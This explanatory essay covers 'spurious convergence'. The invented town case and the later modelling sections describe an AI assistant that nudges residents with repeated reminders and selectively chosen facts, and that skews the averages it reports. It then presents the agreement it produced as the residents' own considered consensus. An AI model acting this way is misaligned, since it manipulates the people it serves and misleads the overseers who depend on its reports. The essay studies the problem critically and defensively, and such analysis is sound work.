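# Spurious convergence in systems that learn values from people they also influence

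## What it means for a system to produce the agreement it finds

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn what people value so that they can act on it. Any such system that also advises those people or chooses what they read can make a mistake called spurious convergence. Its influence draws their views together, and it then treats the agreement as one they reached on their own. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want.

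An invented case shows the shape of it. A town gives 1,000 residents an AI assistant for everyday questions. At the start, and again a year later, the assistant asks each of them how much weight future generations should get against people now alive, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it). The first answers have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers scatter around their mean, of 20. A year later the mean is 60 and the standard deviation 10. If the answers follow a bell curve, two residents picked at random used to differ by about 23 points and now differ by about 11. The assistant reports a consensus that the future should count for somewhat more than the present. (These are invented numbers, as are all later ones about the town.)

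The assistant has found that the residents' answers are closer together, but not why. The residents may have reached agreement by arguing among themselves, or a flood may have made them all think about the long run. The assistant may have gradually persuaded them while it helped with their tax forms. Or half of them may have stopped answering. The reported figures are consistent with all four explanations, and a council that wanted to rewrite its budget based on the report would need to know which one is true.

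### Learning values, and why agreement is attractive

*Value learning* means inferring what people want or value from their choices, ratings, words or modelled reflection, so that a system can act on it. The system's *source population* is the people it learns from, here the residents.

The usual methods assume that the people a system learns from don't change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques model people's preferences with one fixed reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and train the system to score well on it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personal assistants make the same assumption when they target the preferences they currently infer. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly construct their preferences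 during the interaction, so the system helps generate the evidence it learns from. In this *feedback loop*, the system learns from people, influences them, and then learns from them again.

A system that learns values can learn either actual or extrapolated preferences. An actual preference is what someone wants now. An *extrapolated preference* is what the system computes that the person would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's actual preference is for box A, but his extrapolated preference is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Fred can check this extrapolation by opening both boxes. Yudkowsky also has in mind much longer extrapolations,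 such as what someone's opinion would be after fifty more years of growing up, which nobody can check in this way.

*Convergence* is a decrease in the differences between people's preferences, actual or extrapolated. Designers have good reason to hope for it, because any way a system handles disagreement among the people it serves will favour somebody. If everyone agrees, or would agree on reflection, the system can act for all of them and its builders need not choose sides. Yudkowsky wanted this. He wrote that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he hoped to give people no motive to fight over whose values go into the machine.

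Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of his idea in an online encyclopedia, describes doing what everyone would predictably agree on as about "the least jerky thing you can do". Nearly everyone would want not to end up as paperclips, so the system should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people would not agree on them. Arbital also compares the parties to two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron but accept the same experimental method. People who expect different answers can still agree on the question, most easily before anyone has seen the result.

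A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that this avoids taking sides. Giving every living person equal weight is one rule among many. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want future people counted. Agreement within a group doesn't settle who belongs in it. The hope of finding agreement has lasted anyway. In its January 2026 document on the character it wants for its Claude models, Anthropic says that if there is no universal ethics, Claude should be good according to any "basin of consensus" that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grow in ways people endorse.

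### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's essay remains the clearest case of a design that rests on convergence. He asked what a machine powerful enough to remake the world should do first, and answered that it should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer, wherever those wishes converge.

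Each condition covers a different case. Knowing more covers the case of Fred and his boxes. Thinking faster covers someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. Being more the person one wishes to be covers a case in which Fred has decided to kill Steve out of a hatred that Fred himself rejects, and the extrapolation should leave the killing out. Growing up together means that the system simulates people influencing one another as they grow up. Some of the convergence it finds would therefore come from simulated social pressure, and Yudkowsky allows the extrapolation to drop social forces that seem not worth including.

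Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement against it, on a point where those volitions are free of spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you did not. Yudkowsky also tracks distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance there is small, whereas a far-future self who prizes cheesecake for reasons you cannot grasp is very distant.

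So the result depends on how firm and clear preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a firm, clear one in 10%. In the town, 100 residents who firmly and clearly object could outweigh 600 who mildly approve, and the council cannot tell from a drop in standard deviation from 20 to 10 whether 100 such objectors exist. Firm objectors count for a lot under this rule, but for less once they are muddled. If the system also influences people, the easiest way to manufacture coherence would therefore be to leave the 600 alone and tire or confuse the 100.

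Yudkowsky insisted that the procedure must not force volitions to cohere, and he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent. But he expected considerable convergence, because many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts or on poor reasoning, and both should diminish as people know more and think better. He was also open that the proposal was provisional. Before publishing it, he had already moved his rules for how much action a given level of agreement justifies out of the starting design and made them something people might adopt later.

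### The output shapes the future it consults

CEV has the machine predict what people's later selves will value, so that it does nothing now that they would regret. But those later selves would live in a world that the machine had shaped. Yudkowsky noticed this problem and left it open. He wrote that because the output is "one of the major forces shaping the future", he was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem", meaning what to compute first so that the calculation isn't endlessly circular.

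Suppose the town council gives future generations whatever weight the assistant predicts the residents will favour a year from now. That prediction depends on which policy they will have lived under, and the policy depends on the prediction. The assistant can guess a weight, predict what the residents would favour after living under it, use that prediction as the next guess, and repeat until the number stops changing. If the residents' mean moves halfway from 50 towards whatever policy they live under, a guess of 70 yields 60, then 55, then 52.5, and settles at 50. But if the residents come to agree entirely with any policy they live under, a guess of 70 yields 70 and a guess of 20 yields 20. Every number on the scale is then a stable result, and the residents would sincerely endorse any of them once they had lived under it.

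Yudkowsky proposes a similar repetition when a questioner asks how the system should know which wishes are wiser. He replies that the order of evaluation cannot be recursive, but it can "iterate into a steady state", provided the process starts from people's current selves. This condition requires a *baseline*, the preferences people had before contact with the system or would have had without it. After a year of conversation with the assistant, a resident's current preferences are no longer that baseline.

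Arbital's restatement deals with part of the problem. It rejects simply predicting what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because "the AI itself impacts this", and instead requires progress to be defined as change that comes from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better. This removes the system's real future influence from the question, but somebody still has to choose the facts and arguments.

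Yudkowsky guessed at another protection, that a CEV should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning. Otherwise they might stop working out their own philosophies and one day get back the reply "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." The town's assistant lacks this protection because it talks all day with the people whose values it learns.

### Three places where influence enters

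A system can affect people's minds, the answers they give, or its own simulation of their reflection. Any one of these effects can turn the town's first result (mean 50, standard deviation 20) into its second (mean 60, standard deviation 10).

One way a system can produce the agreement it finds is by changing people's minds. Suppose that over the year the assistant moves every resident halfway from their first answer towards 70, so that someone at 30 goes to 50 and someone at 90 goes to 80. The mean becomes 60 and the standard deviation 10. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for a sinister version, in which a system's own objectives end up encoded in its users' preferences after long interaction. But a system can have this effect without any bad motive. In its document, Anthropic worries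 that a model in conversation with so many people could contribute to "a homogenization of views" by nudging them towards its own. *Homogenisation* is the broader term for a loss of variety in a population's views or expression, whatever the cause.

The nearest real counterpart to the residents may be the participants in experiments with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for mediating group discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes how one language model drafts statements for a group, another predicts how far members will endorse them, and the system searches for a statement likely to win broad agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups ended less divided than they began, and that in a demographically representative UK sample, positions shifted convergently across groups on certain topics. The system's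 part in the agreement is explicit in these experiments, but the town's report omits it.

An assistant can influence the answers it collects without changing anyone's mind. Suppose every resident still thinks what they thought at the start, but those who first answered below 45 or above 82 have grown tired of the assistant and ignore its second survey. The remaining 540 or so residents give answers with a mean of about 60 and a standard deviation of about 10.

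The agreement a system finds depends on how it asks as well as on who answers. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical, and they conclude that asking for a preference is itself an intervention in it. *Toward building deliberative digital media* says that showing people an AI-written consensus statement may amount to "leading the witness". In Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023), about 1,000 Americans helped to pick rules for a chatbot, and the company reported a "high degree of consensus" on most statements, alongside two distinct opinion groups. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast an average of 34 votes each, so the average participant judged about 3% of them. Nothing suggests that anyone steered the result, but consensus in such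 an exercise depends on which statements each person sees, and software usually selects those.

The third place is the simulation. The assistant surveys all 1,000 residents in fair wording, gets 50 and 20, and then computes what each would say after a month of thinking and reading, with the assistant choosing the reading list. If the simulated residents move halfway towards 70, the report again gives 60 and 10, now as what the town would want on reflection, even though no living resident has changed their mind or skipped a question. Yudkowsky conceded that the name of such a procedure guarantees nothing, since someone could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

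Designers can also produce agreement in a subtler way, by trying another definition of reflection when one yields none. Yudkowsky permits them to vary only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders of evaluation to use, with a human judge checking the final answer. Arbital advises more caution about repeated attempts, because after a dozen of them, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. How far to extrapolate is also disputed, and different stopping points may give different answers.

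### Two residents who moved by the same amount

Vera and Colin both answered 30 at the start and 50 a year later. Vera had assumed that nothing the town does now could matter to anyone a century from now. When she asked about garden soil, the assistant mentioned that the old landfill has no lining and that, according to the county's survey, its seepage will reach the wells in about eighty years. She looked up the survey, which is accurate, argued with her brother about it, and raised her answer. The assistant gave Colin no such fact, but it ended its replies about bus times and recipes with a reminder that future generations count too. After about three hundred reminders he answered 50, and he now sincerely holds that view.

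Neither Vera nor Colin would have moved without the assistant, so both contributed to *induced convergence*, which is convergence that would not have happened without the system's influence. The term is neutral and refers only to the cause. Vera's share is also *genuine convergence*, which comes from people's own reflection, with or without help. *Spurious convergence* is induced convergence that does not come from people's own reflection but is interpreted as if it did. Colin's share becomes spurious when the assistant counts his 50 as a considered view. It would not be spurious if the assistant reported that he gave way after three hundred reminders, even though the pressure on him would be the same.

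Vera and Colin are identical in the assistant's data, where each has a 30 followed by a 50. Any difference between them lies in how their answers came to change, which a survey of those answers does not record. Carroll and colleagues run into the same limit in a toy model where an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad of the change. The influence looks plainly wrong, but they can make it seem desirable by changing only the story and keeping the mathematics the same.

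Vera's case isn't entirely free of the problem either. Under Anthropic's document, its models should influence people by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments, and not by techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Vera's change of mind meets that standard, which is one of several in dispute, and Colin's doesn't. But the assistant chose which true thing to tell her. It could have told her, just as truthfully, that the town would lose its clinic if it lined the landfill, and she might then have stayed at 30. If it told the other 999 residents about the landfill and never about the clinic, each of them could have reflected as carefully as Vera did, and their views could still have ended up closer together because of what the assistant left out.

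## How much agreement proves when everyone heard the same adviser

Suppose 1,000 residents sincerely tell the town council that the old landfill is leaking. The council has many separate reasons to send an engineer if each resident has tasted the water. But if they all read about the leak in one newsletter, the council has only one reason, which is whatever the editor knew, and the other 999 reports add almost nothing.

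The town's assistant is in the editor's position, because it talked to everyone for a year and then reported that they agree. From that agreement, the council might conclude that future generations really do deserve somewhat more weight than the present, or that the residents would favour this if they thought it over for themselves. Philosophers who write about agreement as evidence mostly have the first conclusion in mind, but a system that learns values usually needs the second. Much of the philosophers' reasoning also applies to the second conclusion, but not all of it.

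### Why people agree

The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that agreement and disagreement both need explaining, and that what we can learn from either depends on the explanation. When scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the answer represents how things are. He argues that this explanation would not be correct if people converged on very general ethical questions. He thinks human beings might well end up with the same ethical outlook, but his contrast with science would still hold because it concerns why people agree, not whether they do.

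Williams also gives a test for knowledge that applies to the town. If I look at a die and see a six, I know it came up six partly because I would have believed it was a four if it had come up four. A belief "tracks the truth", a phrase Williams borrows from Robert Nozick, if it would have been different had the facts been different. Vera raised her answer because of a county survey, and if the county had found the landfill safely lined, she would have read that and stayed at 30. But Colin would have received his three hundred reminders no matter how much the future deserved.

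This still leaves room for knowledge in ethics. When residents call a neighbour's treatment of his dog brutal, the word applies only under certain conditions, and others who understand it can look at the dog. Williams thinks that the world guides agreement on such terms (his other examples include "coward" and "gratitude"). He doubts that the same is true of questions people can ask only in very general words such as "right", and how to weigh future people against present ones is such a question. Hilary Putnam's lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* challenges the account of science behind Williams's contrast between science and ethics, so a reader who sides with Putnam may not accept that ethics is worse off. The town's problem remains either way, because the assistant's influence could explain the agreement without moral facts or the residents' own reflection.

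Later in the book, Williams takes a question from critical theory, a tradition of social criticism. Did people in past hierarchies accept the justification for a power only because that power had made them accept it? If so, their acceptance did nothing to justify the power. The assistant may have produced the consensus in its favor, so the council should ask the same question before relying on that consensus to give the assistant a say over the budget.

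### Telling shared knowledge from mere agreement

Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, set out signs by which an outsider could recognise a consensus based on knowledge, first in a 2003 article and again in a book chapter, *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge* (2004). The group must be uncoerced, heterogeneous and sufficiently large. Tucker argues that once an outsider has ruled out threats, shared biases and chance, shared knowledge is the best remaining explanation for the agreement. *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller 2013) reports that Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment, in which experimenters can attribute an effect to the property they are testing if the people in the test group have no other property in common.

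The residents seem to pass Tucker's test. There are 1,000 of them, nobody threatened them, and they differ in age, work, religion and politics. Godfrey (2025), *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes a passage from Tucker's book saying that hundreds of people are usually enough if they are spread across places, institutions and professions. But Tucker needs a group whose members have nothing in common that could otherwise explain why they agree, and these residents all talk to the assistant. A pollster who recorded their ages, jobs and churches would miss this. Adding more residents wouldn't help, because a larger group makes coincidence less likely but doesn't remove the influence of a shared adviser. The absence of coercion is also less clear than it looks. Godfrey's post opens with a line from the philosopher Alvin Goldman that lists totalitarian control of information, along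 with brainwashing and the rack, among the ways to produce a consensus. An assistant that answers everybody's questions is far less extreme than any of these, but it does have unusual control over what the town hears.

Tucker also says the dissenters should be similar enough that some bias could explain their dissent. His example is creationism. People of many faiths and none accept Darwinian evolution, while the creationists who reject it are nearly all biblical fundamentalists, most of them American Protestants. This rule could badly mislead the town's council. Suppose 60 residents still want a low weight for the future, and they are the ones who hardly ever use the assistant. A council that followed the rule would blame their dissent on this shared habit. Yet these 60 are the closest thing the town has to a *holdout group*, people kept away from the system so that others can be compared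 with them. They are an imperfect one because they chose to stay away, but the council should listen to them more carefully than to anyone else.

Miller thinks that Tucker underestimates how easily unrelated biases can push in the same direction. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, though no single bias was common to all of them. An eminent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, physiologists doubted that bacteria could live in stomach acid, and drug companies had little interest in a cure that took one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself to support the bacterial theory.

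Miller therefore proposes three conditions of his own, which a group can meet to varying degrees. The first, social calibration, requires that people agree on what they are agreeing about and on what counts as evidence for it. Surveys meet this condition poorly. Miller cites Steve Fuller's complaint that pollsters don't check whether everyone understands a question the same way, and that they can change the apparent consensus by rewording it. One resident who answers 60 may be thinking of her grandchildren, and another of people ten thousand years from now.

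The next condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that the consensus should rest on varied lines of evidence that all seem to support it, and nobody should have ignored or suppressed evidence against it. The residents may have varied reasons, from the wells to the town's debts. But if the assistant supplied those reasons and never mentioned the clinic that the town would lose by lining the landfill, the evidence supports one conclusion because of how the assistant selected it.

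Miller's last condition is social diversity, and his argument for it comes closest to the town's problem. If epidemiologists and chemists all concluded that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies had paid for every study, knowledge would not be the best explanation of their agreement, even though they had used quite different methods. Miller would want to see the same result from researchers with other sources of money, and the council should likewise want to see it from residents who had a different adviser, or none.

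How much a resident's agreement counts after she has heard the assistant depends on how critically she listened. Miller discusses Goldman's case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them, so their agreement adds nothing to his word. A listener who thinks critically does add something, because she would have been less likely to accept a false claim. On this view, Vera's agreement counts for more than Colin's, but for less than that of someone who found the county survey without help. Miller objects that a strict demand for independence would also discredit groups whose members rely on one another's work or argue their way to a better answer. That is a good reason not to discard every view that people reached by talking to each other, but the council still has to compare how likely the agreement was if the claim is true with how likely it was if the claim is false.

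### How far the report should move the council

Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a number. Let H be the hypothesis that the residents would have come to agree on their own reflection, and let A be the agreement that the assistant reports. Then

P(H given A) = P(A given H) × P(H) / [P(A given H) × P(H) + P(A given not-H) × P(not-H)].

Suppose the council starts by giving H a probability of 0.3 (all the figures for the town are invented), and suppose first that the assistant only listens. Agreement then has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, since a badly run survey could still produce it. Out of 1,000 such towns, H would be true in 300, of which 240 would report agreement, and false in 700, of which 70 would report agreement. So 240 of the 310 agreeing towns would have agreed by themselves, and the council should raise its probability for H from 0.3 to about 0.77.

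With a persuasive assistant, the two probabilities become 0.95 and 0.85. Of the 1,000 towns, 285 agree and would have done so anyway, while 595 agree only because of something else, usually the assistant. The council should raise its estimate from 0.3 to 285/880, or about 0.32. Towns that would have agreed anyway are now even more likely to report agreement, but this doesn't help because the update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which has fallen from 8 to about 1.1.

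Disagreement would still be evidence against H. With the persuasive assistant, a town fails to agree with probability 0.05 if H is true and 0.15 if it is false, so hearing that a town still disagreed would lower the council's probability for H from 0.3 to about 0.13. The more persuasive an adviser is, the more attention the council should pay to people who still disagree with it.

In practice the council won't know which kind of assistant it has. If it thinks the two kinds are equally likely, a report of agreement raises the probability of H from 0.3 to about 0.44, but it raises the probability that the assistant is persuasive by more, from 0.5 to about 0.74.

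All of this depends on the 0.85, which the council can't determine from the survey. It would need an experiment that estimates the assistant's influence. It would also have to avoid treating each year's survey as independent evidence, because a system that learns from people it has already influenced counts the same influence again.

### How many voices the town is worth

The hope that crowds are wise depends heavily on independence. Condorcet's jury theorems show, roughly, that a large enough group will reach the right answer by majority vote if its members judge independently and enough of them are more likely to be right than wrong. Miller notes that it is hard to say in which real cases people judge independently.

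For estimates of a quantity there is a simple formula for what is lost when they don't. If n people each make an estimate, and r is the average correlation between their errors, the mean of their estimates is as accurate as the mean from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people with unrelated errors. When r is 0, one person's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and 1,000 people are worth 1,000. When r is 1, they all make the same mistake and are worth one. At r = 0.05, which sounds harmless, 1,000 residents are worth 1,000/50.95, or about 20.

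Suppose the council asks everyone how many years it will take the landfill's seepage to reach the wells, and a typical answer is wrong by 20 years. Each resident's error is partly her own, because she misremembered a figure or guessed, and partly shared with everyone else, because the assistant described the soil slightly wrongly. The individual parts mostly cancel out in the mean, but the shared part remains. If the correlation between residents' errors, r, is 0.05, the shared part will typically put the town's mean off by about 4.5 years (20 times the square root of 0.05). If the errors were unrelated, the mean would typically be off by about eight months. Asking more people hardly helps, because the answers can never be worth more than those of 1/r independent residents, which here is 20. A hundred residents are worth about 17 independent ones, and even a million would be worth no more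 than 20.

The formula holds for a plain mean of estimates whose errors are about equally large and don't lean high or low. If the assistant always pushes answers upwards, the mean is also biased, and the town is worse off than 20 honest guessers. The council can't find r from one set of answers, because an error that everyone makes shifts all the answers together without changing their spread. The residents can therefore look precise while they are all wrong. To estimate r, the council needs many questions with known answers.

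The formula is harder to apply to values because it relies on errors, and an error is a distance from the truth. The seepage has a true arrival date. If there is also a true weight for future generations, the formula applies in principle, but nobody can measure how far each resident is from that weight. If the council only wants to know what each resident favours, the truth differs from person to person, and their values may be correlated without anyone being in error. For example, if all 1,000 residents prize the river because they grew up beside it, their views are strongly correlated, but the council would still be wrong to treat them as 20 people. Each resident gets a say because she will have to live with the budget, however little her voice adds as evidence.

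The council can legitimately use the formula here only if it defines a resident's error as the gap between her answer and the one she would have reached by reflecting on her own. An assistant that talks to everyone will make those gaps correlated, and the formula then describes how poorly the mean answer reflects what the town would have thought without it. But to calculate r, the council would need to know the answers residents would have reached on their own, and if it knew those, it wouldn't need the formula.

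### Whether people were converging anyway

The council's starting figure of 0.3 may be too low, since the residents could have been going to agree anyway. Two arguments support this, but Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought examine both in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) and think each gives only weak evidence of future convergence. The first is that people with very different outlooks already want health, wealth and freedom, and many of their moral quarrels turn out to be about facts. The second is that opinion on slavery, democracy and the position of women has moved in one broad direction for a couple of centuries.

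Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people now agree largely on things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only getting what you want can build a hospital together. If they later become able to shape lives in detail, the first may aim for a uniform bliss with few desires left, which the second may regard as a loss. People also have practical reasons to conform, and conformity can turn into conviction. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church had a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that hardly anyone has done much moral reflection so far. Views that are close now may move apart with more reflection, just as two people who set out from the same spot will be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after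 a hundred miles.

We are products of the process that led to modern values, so it is no surprise that we approve of where it led. Liberal values may have spread through one wave of change that could have gone differently, or because industrial economies reward them, or because trade makes it advantageous to conform. None of these explanations implies that the trend will continue. Even real progress often depended on wronged groups who could protest and strike for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither can the future people whose interests the town is trying to weigh.

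Moorhouse and MacAskill test a very demanding kind of agreement, in which most people with power find the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. A town whose answers have a standard deviation of 10 falls far short of that, so Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments don't show that its residents would have stayed as divided as they were. The arguments do weaken the case for using history to raise the council's starting figure above 0.3. The starting figure matters a good deal. If the council began at 0.1, the report from the assistant that only listens would take it to 0.47, and the report from the persuasive one to 0.11.

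They expect people to drift apart partly because people may rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. The town has a single assistant, so it lacks that source of variety. Its residents can therefore come to agree more easily, whatever they would have thought without the assistant.

### The case of arithmetic

Someone could object that this reasoning discredits too much. Nearly everyone in the town learned multiplication from the same few primary-school teachers. They all agree that seven eights are 56, and nobody trusts that answer less because of who taught it to them.

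When a class learns from one teacher that seven times eight is 56, the pupils' agreement is still good evidence, because any of them can lay out seven rows of eight tiles and count them. If the teacher had taught them 54, some child would have found the mistake or some shopkeeper would have lost money by it, and the class would have been unlikely to go on agreeing. If the pupils had never counted anything, the agreement of even a thousand of them would add nothing to the teacher's word.

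A common source doesn't make a belief false, and it doesn't make agreement worthless when people have another way to find out whether the belief is true. Miller similarly says that when a consensus fails his conditions, the agreement gives no extra reason to believe the claim, but the reasons behind it may still be excellent. The council can ignore how many people agree and read the county survey.

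The residents can check some of their current beliefs much as they would check arithmetic, such as whether the landfill has a lining and when the seepage will reach the wells. They have no similar way to check how much weight future generations should get. Williams denies that ethics works like mathematics, because any consistent piece of mathematics can be part of the subject, whereas consistent ethical outlooks can conflict, and there are too many plausible explanations of why people hold the outlooks they do. A resident who moved from 50 to 60 can verify every fact the assistant told her, but she can only judge for herself whether those facts justify the ten-point change, and the assistant has been helping her make such judgments for a year.

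## How learning and advising in a loop makes people agree

The town's assistant can produce a consensus without trying to persuade anybody. It can do this by telling residents what the town thinks and then asking them again, as long as they take some notice of what they hear. Two simple models show how this happens. In the first, residents drift towards an average. In the second, they gather evidence but mistake their own opinions for somebody else's when the assistant repeats them.

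### An assistant that only reports the average

Suppose that once a month the assistant works out the average of the residents' answers and mentions it when the subject comes up. The average is 50, the assistant reports it accurately, and it adds no argument. Each resident then moves a tenth of the way from her own answer towards the average, so someone at 90 goes to 86 and someone at 10 goes to 14. (These numbers are invented, like all the others for the town.)

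Everyone's distance from the average shrinks by a tenth each round, so the standard deviation does too. It falls from 20 to 18 in the first round, to about 12 after five rounds and to about 7 after ten (20 × 0.9^10). After ten rounds, the resident who began at 90 is at 64 and the one who began at 10 is at 36. The average is still 50, because the upward and downward moves cancel out.

The assistant could now truthfully report that the town is much closer to agreement than before. But no resident has come across a new fact or argument, and the council has learned nothing from the final survey, because anyone who knew the first answers could have calculated the last ones. All of this convergence is induced, and it becomes spurious if the council mistakes it for the result of reflection.

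Moving towards the average would improve most residents' guesses on a question of fact, such as when the landfill's seepage will reach the wells, as long as their errors were unrelated. But a resident who is far from the average on how much the future should count may have different values rather than be making an error.

Small inaccuracies also build up. If the assistant reports the average 2 points too high each time, the mean rises by 0.2 points a round and reaches 52 after ten rounds, while the standard deviation falls to 7 as before. Nothing pulls the mean back, because each new average is calculated from answers that have already shifted. After 50 rounds the mean would be 60 and the residents' answers would hardly differ. But the assistant's figure would never have been more than 2 points from the residents' current average, so anyone spot-checking it would find it nearly right every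 time.

This kind of loop brings people together much faster than it moves them as a group. In the town's first report, the standard deviation halved while the mean rose by 10 points. If the assistant reported accurate averages, the standard deviation would halve in six or seven rounds, but the assistant would have to overstate the average by about 15 points every month to raise the mean by 10 points in that time. A simpler way to get the same result would be for the assistant never to update, and to tell everyone each month that the average was 70. After six or seven rounds, the residents' mean would be about 60 and their standard deviation about 10.

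### When people hear their own opinions back

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a model in which the evidence people gather for themselves can fail to correct them, even if they keep gathering it indefinitely.

In the model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, μ. At every step, each person takes a new measurement of μ that is noisy but right on average. Her *private belief* is the plain average of her own measurements so far. Its precision (one divided by its variance) measures how confident she should be in it, and grows by the same amount with each measurement. Her *aggregate belief* combines her private belief with what the adviser tells her, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The adviser sees only the aggregate beliefs, which it combines into one and broadcasts.

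A table of numbers called the trust matrix, W, sets how far each member believes each other member. The entry in row i and column j is the factor by which i multiplies the precision that j claims. At 0, i ignores j. At 0.5, i treats j's belief as half as precise as j claims, and at 1, i accepts the claim in full. In the version with one adviser, only two values matter: λ1, the adviser's trust in each person, and λ2, each person's trust in the adviser. The people don't talk to one another. If p stands for the members' private precisions and q for their aggregate ones, then

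q (next step) = p (next step) + W × q (this step),

and the beliefs themselves combine in the same way, weighted by their precision.

This is the correct way to combine independent sources, but these sources aren't independent. Vera tells the assistant what she thinks, the assistant mixes her view with everyone else's, and she hears the mixture as a second opinion. Part of it is her own view, and much of the rest reached her in earlier rounds. She counts it all again and reports back with more confidence, which the assistant passes on to the other residents. Qiu and colleagues think this mistake is likely in real systems because developers train models on people's preferences as though the models had not influenced those preferences, and users treat the model as an objective third party.

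Whether the double-counting does lasting harm depends on how much confidence returns after one trip round the loop. Suppose everyone's aggregate belief has precision q. The adviser discounts each person's precision to λ1 × q and adds up N − 1 of them, and each person then discounts the total by λ2. So what comes back to her is q multiplied by (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2, and the threshold is

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1.

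If the product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, new measurements keep their influence, and everyone's aggregate belief approaches μ. If the product is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last. Confidence from the loop grows exponentially, while a person's own evidence grows by a fixed amount per step. A new measurement soon has almost no effect, and the group keeps whatever belief its early measurements suggested. Qiu and colleagues prove that in this case the probability of settling on exactly μ is zero.

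With 100 people and one adviser (N = 101), the product is exactly 1 when both trust values are 0.1, so the group is at the threshold even though each side discounts the other's confidence tenfold. If both values are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and only 12% of an echo is left after ten trips. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21 and ten trips make the echo almost seven times as strong. In the town of 1,000 residents, trust of about 0.032 in each direction would be enough to reach the threshold. In Qiu and colleagues' numerical runs, groups approached the truth when the product was 0.9. At 1.0 they still tended towards it but became overconfident, and at 1.1 all fifteen runs converged on a wrong value.

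The main text states the theorem with the symbol for the private mean, but the proof in the appendix is about the aggregate belief, which is the one that can lock in. A private mean is the average of someone's own measurements, so it approaches μ whatever other people do.

Qiu and colleagues warn in a footnote that people trust each source less as groups grow, so the threshold may be harder to cross in a large group than it looks. A poll of five million strangers, for example, may move someone less than a talk with five friends. Lock-in also depends on how the assistant weighs residents' confidence. If it gave each of the 1,000 residents a thousandth of the confidence she claims, the number of residents would cancel out of the product, and the group would lock in only if residents trusted the assistant more than its stated confidence warranted.

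A group with zero chance of being exactly right can still come close. For 100 people with trust of 0.11 in each direction, the model's equations give a typical locked-in error of about 2% of the error in a single measurement. The error is usually small because the belief freezes only after pooling many measurements from 100 independent people. The greater danger is that the early measurements share a mistake. If the assistant's description of the soil made everyone's first guesses ten years too high, a group above the threshold would permanently keep some of that error, however accurate the later evidence was.

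When there is a single true answer, people end up agreeing both below and above the threshold. Below it, they agree because they have found μ, and above it, because they have stopped responding to new evidence. The council would see a similar fall in standard deviation in both cases, so it would learn more by giving residents strong new evidence and seeing whether they still respond.

### A hundred simulated people

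Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They included whether population decline would be good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring.

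In every round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave one of its own, and each simulated person then updated their opinion. Each person's instructions described the authority as an expert and specified how much to trust it, but the authority's opinions came from the group. Another model placed every statement on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

Opinions became less varied on all four topics, and the groups finished near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the simulated people started in two camps with a mean close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues found the same convergence on extremes in eight runs.

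An accurate average could have brought the two camps together only at 0.5, so the move to 0.9 needs another explanation. The instructions may explain it. They required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, state it in fewer than ten words, and avoid calling the issue complex. They also required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions rather than blend them. Every participant was also a copy of the same small model, so any leaning in that model would push the whole group in one direction.

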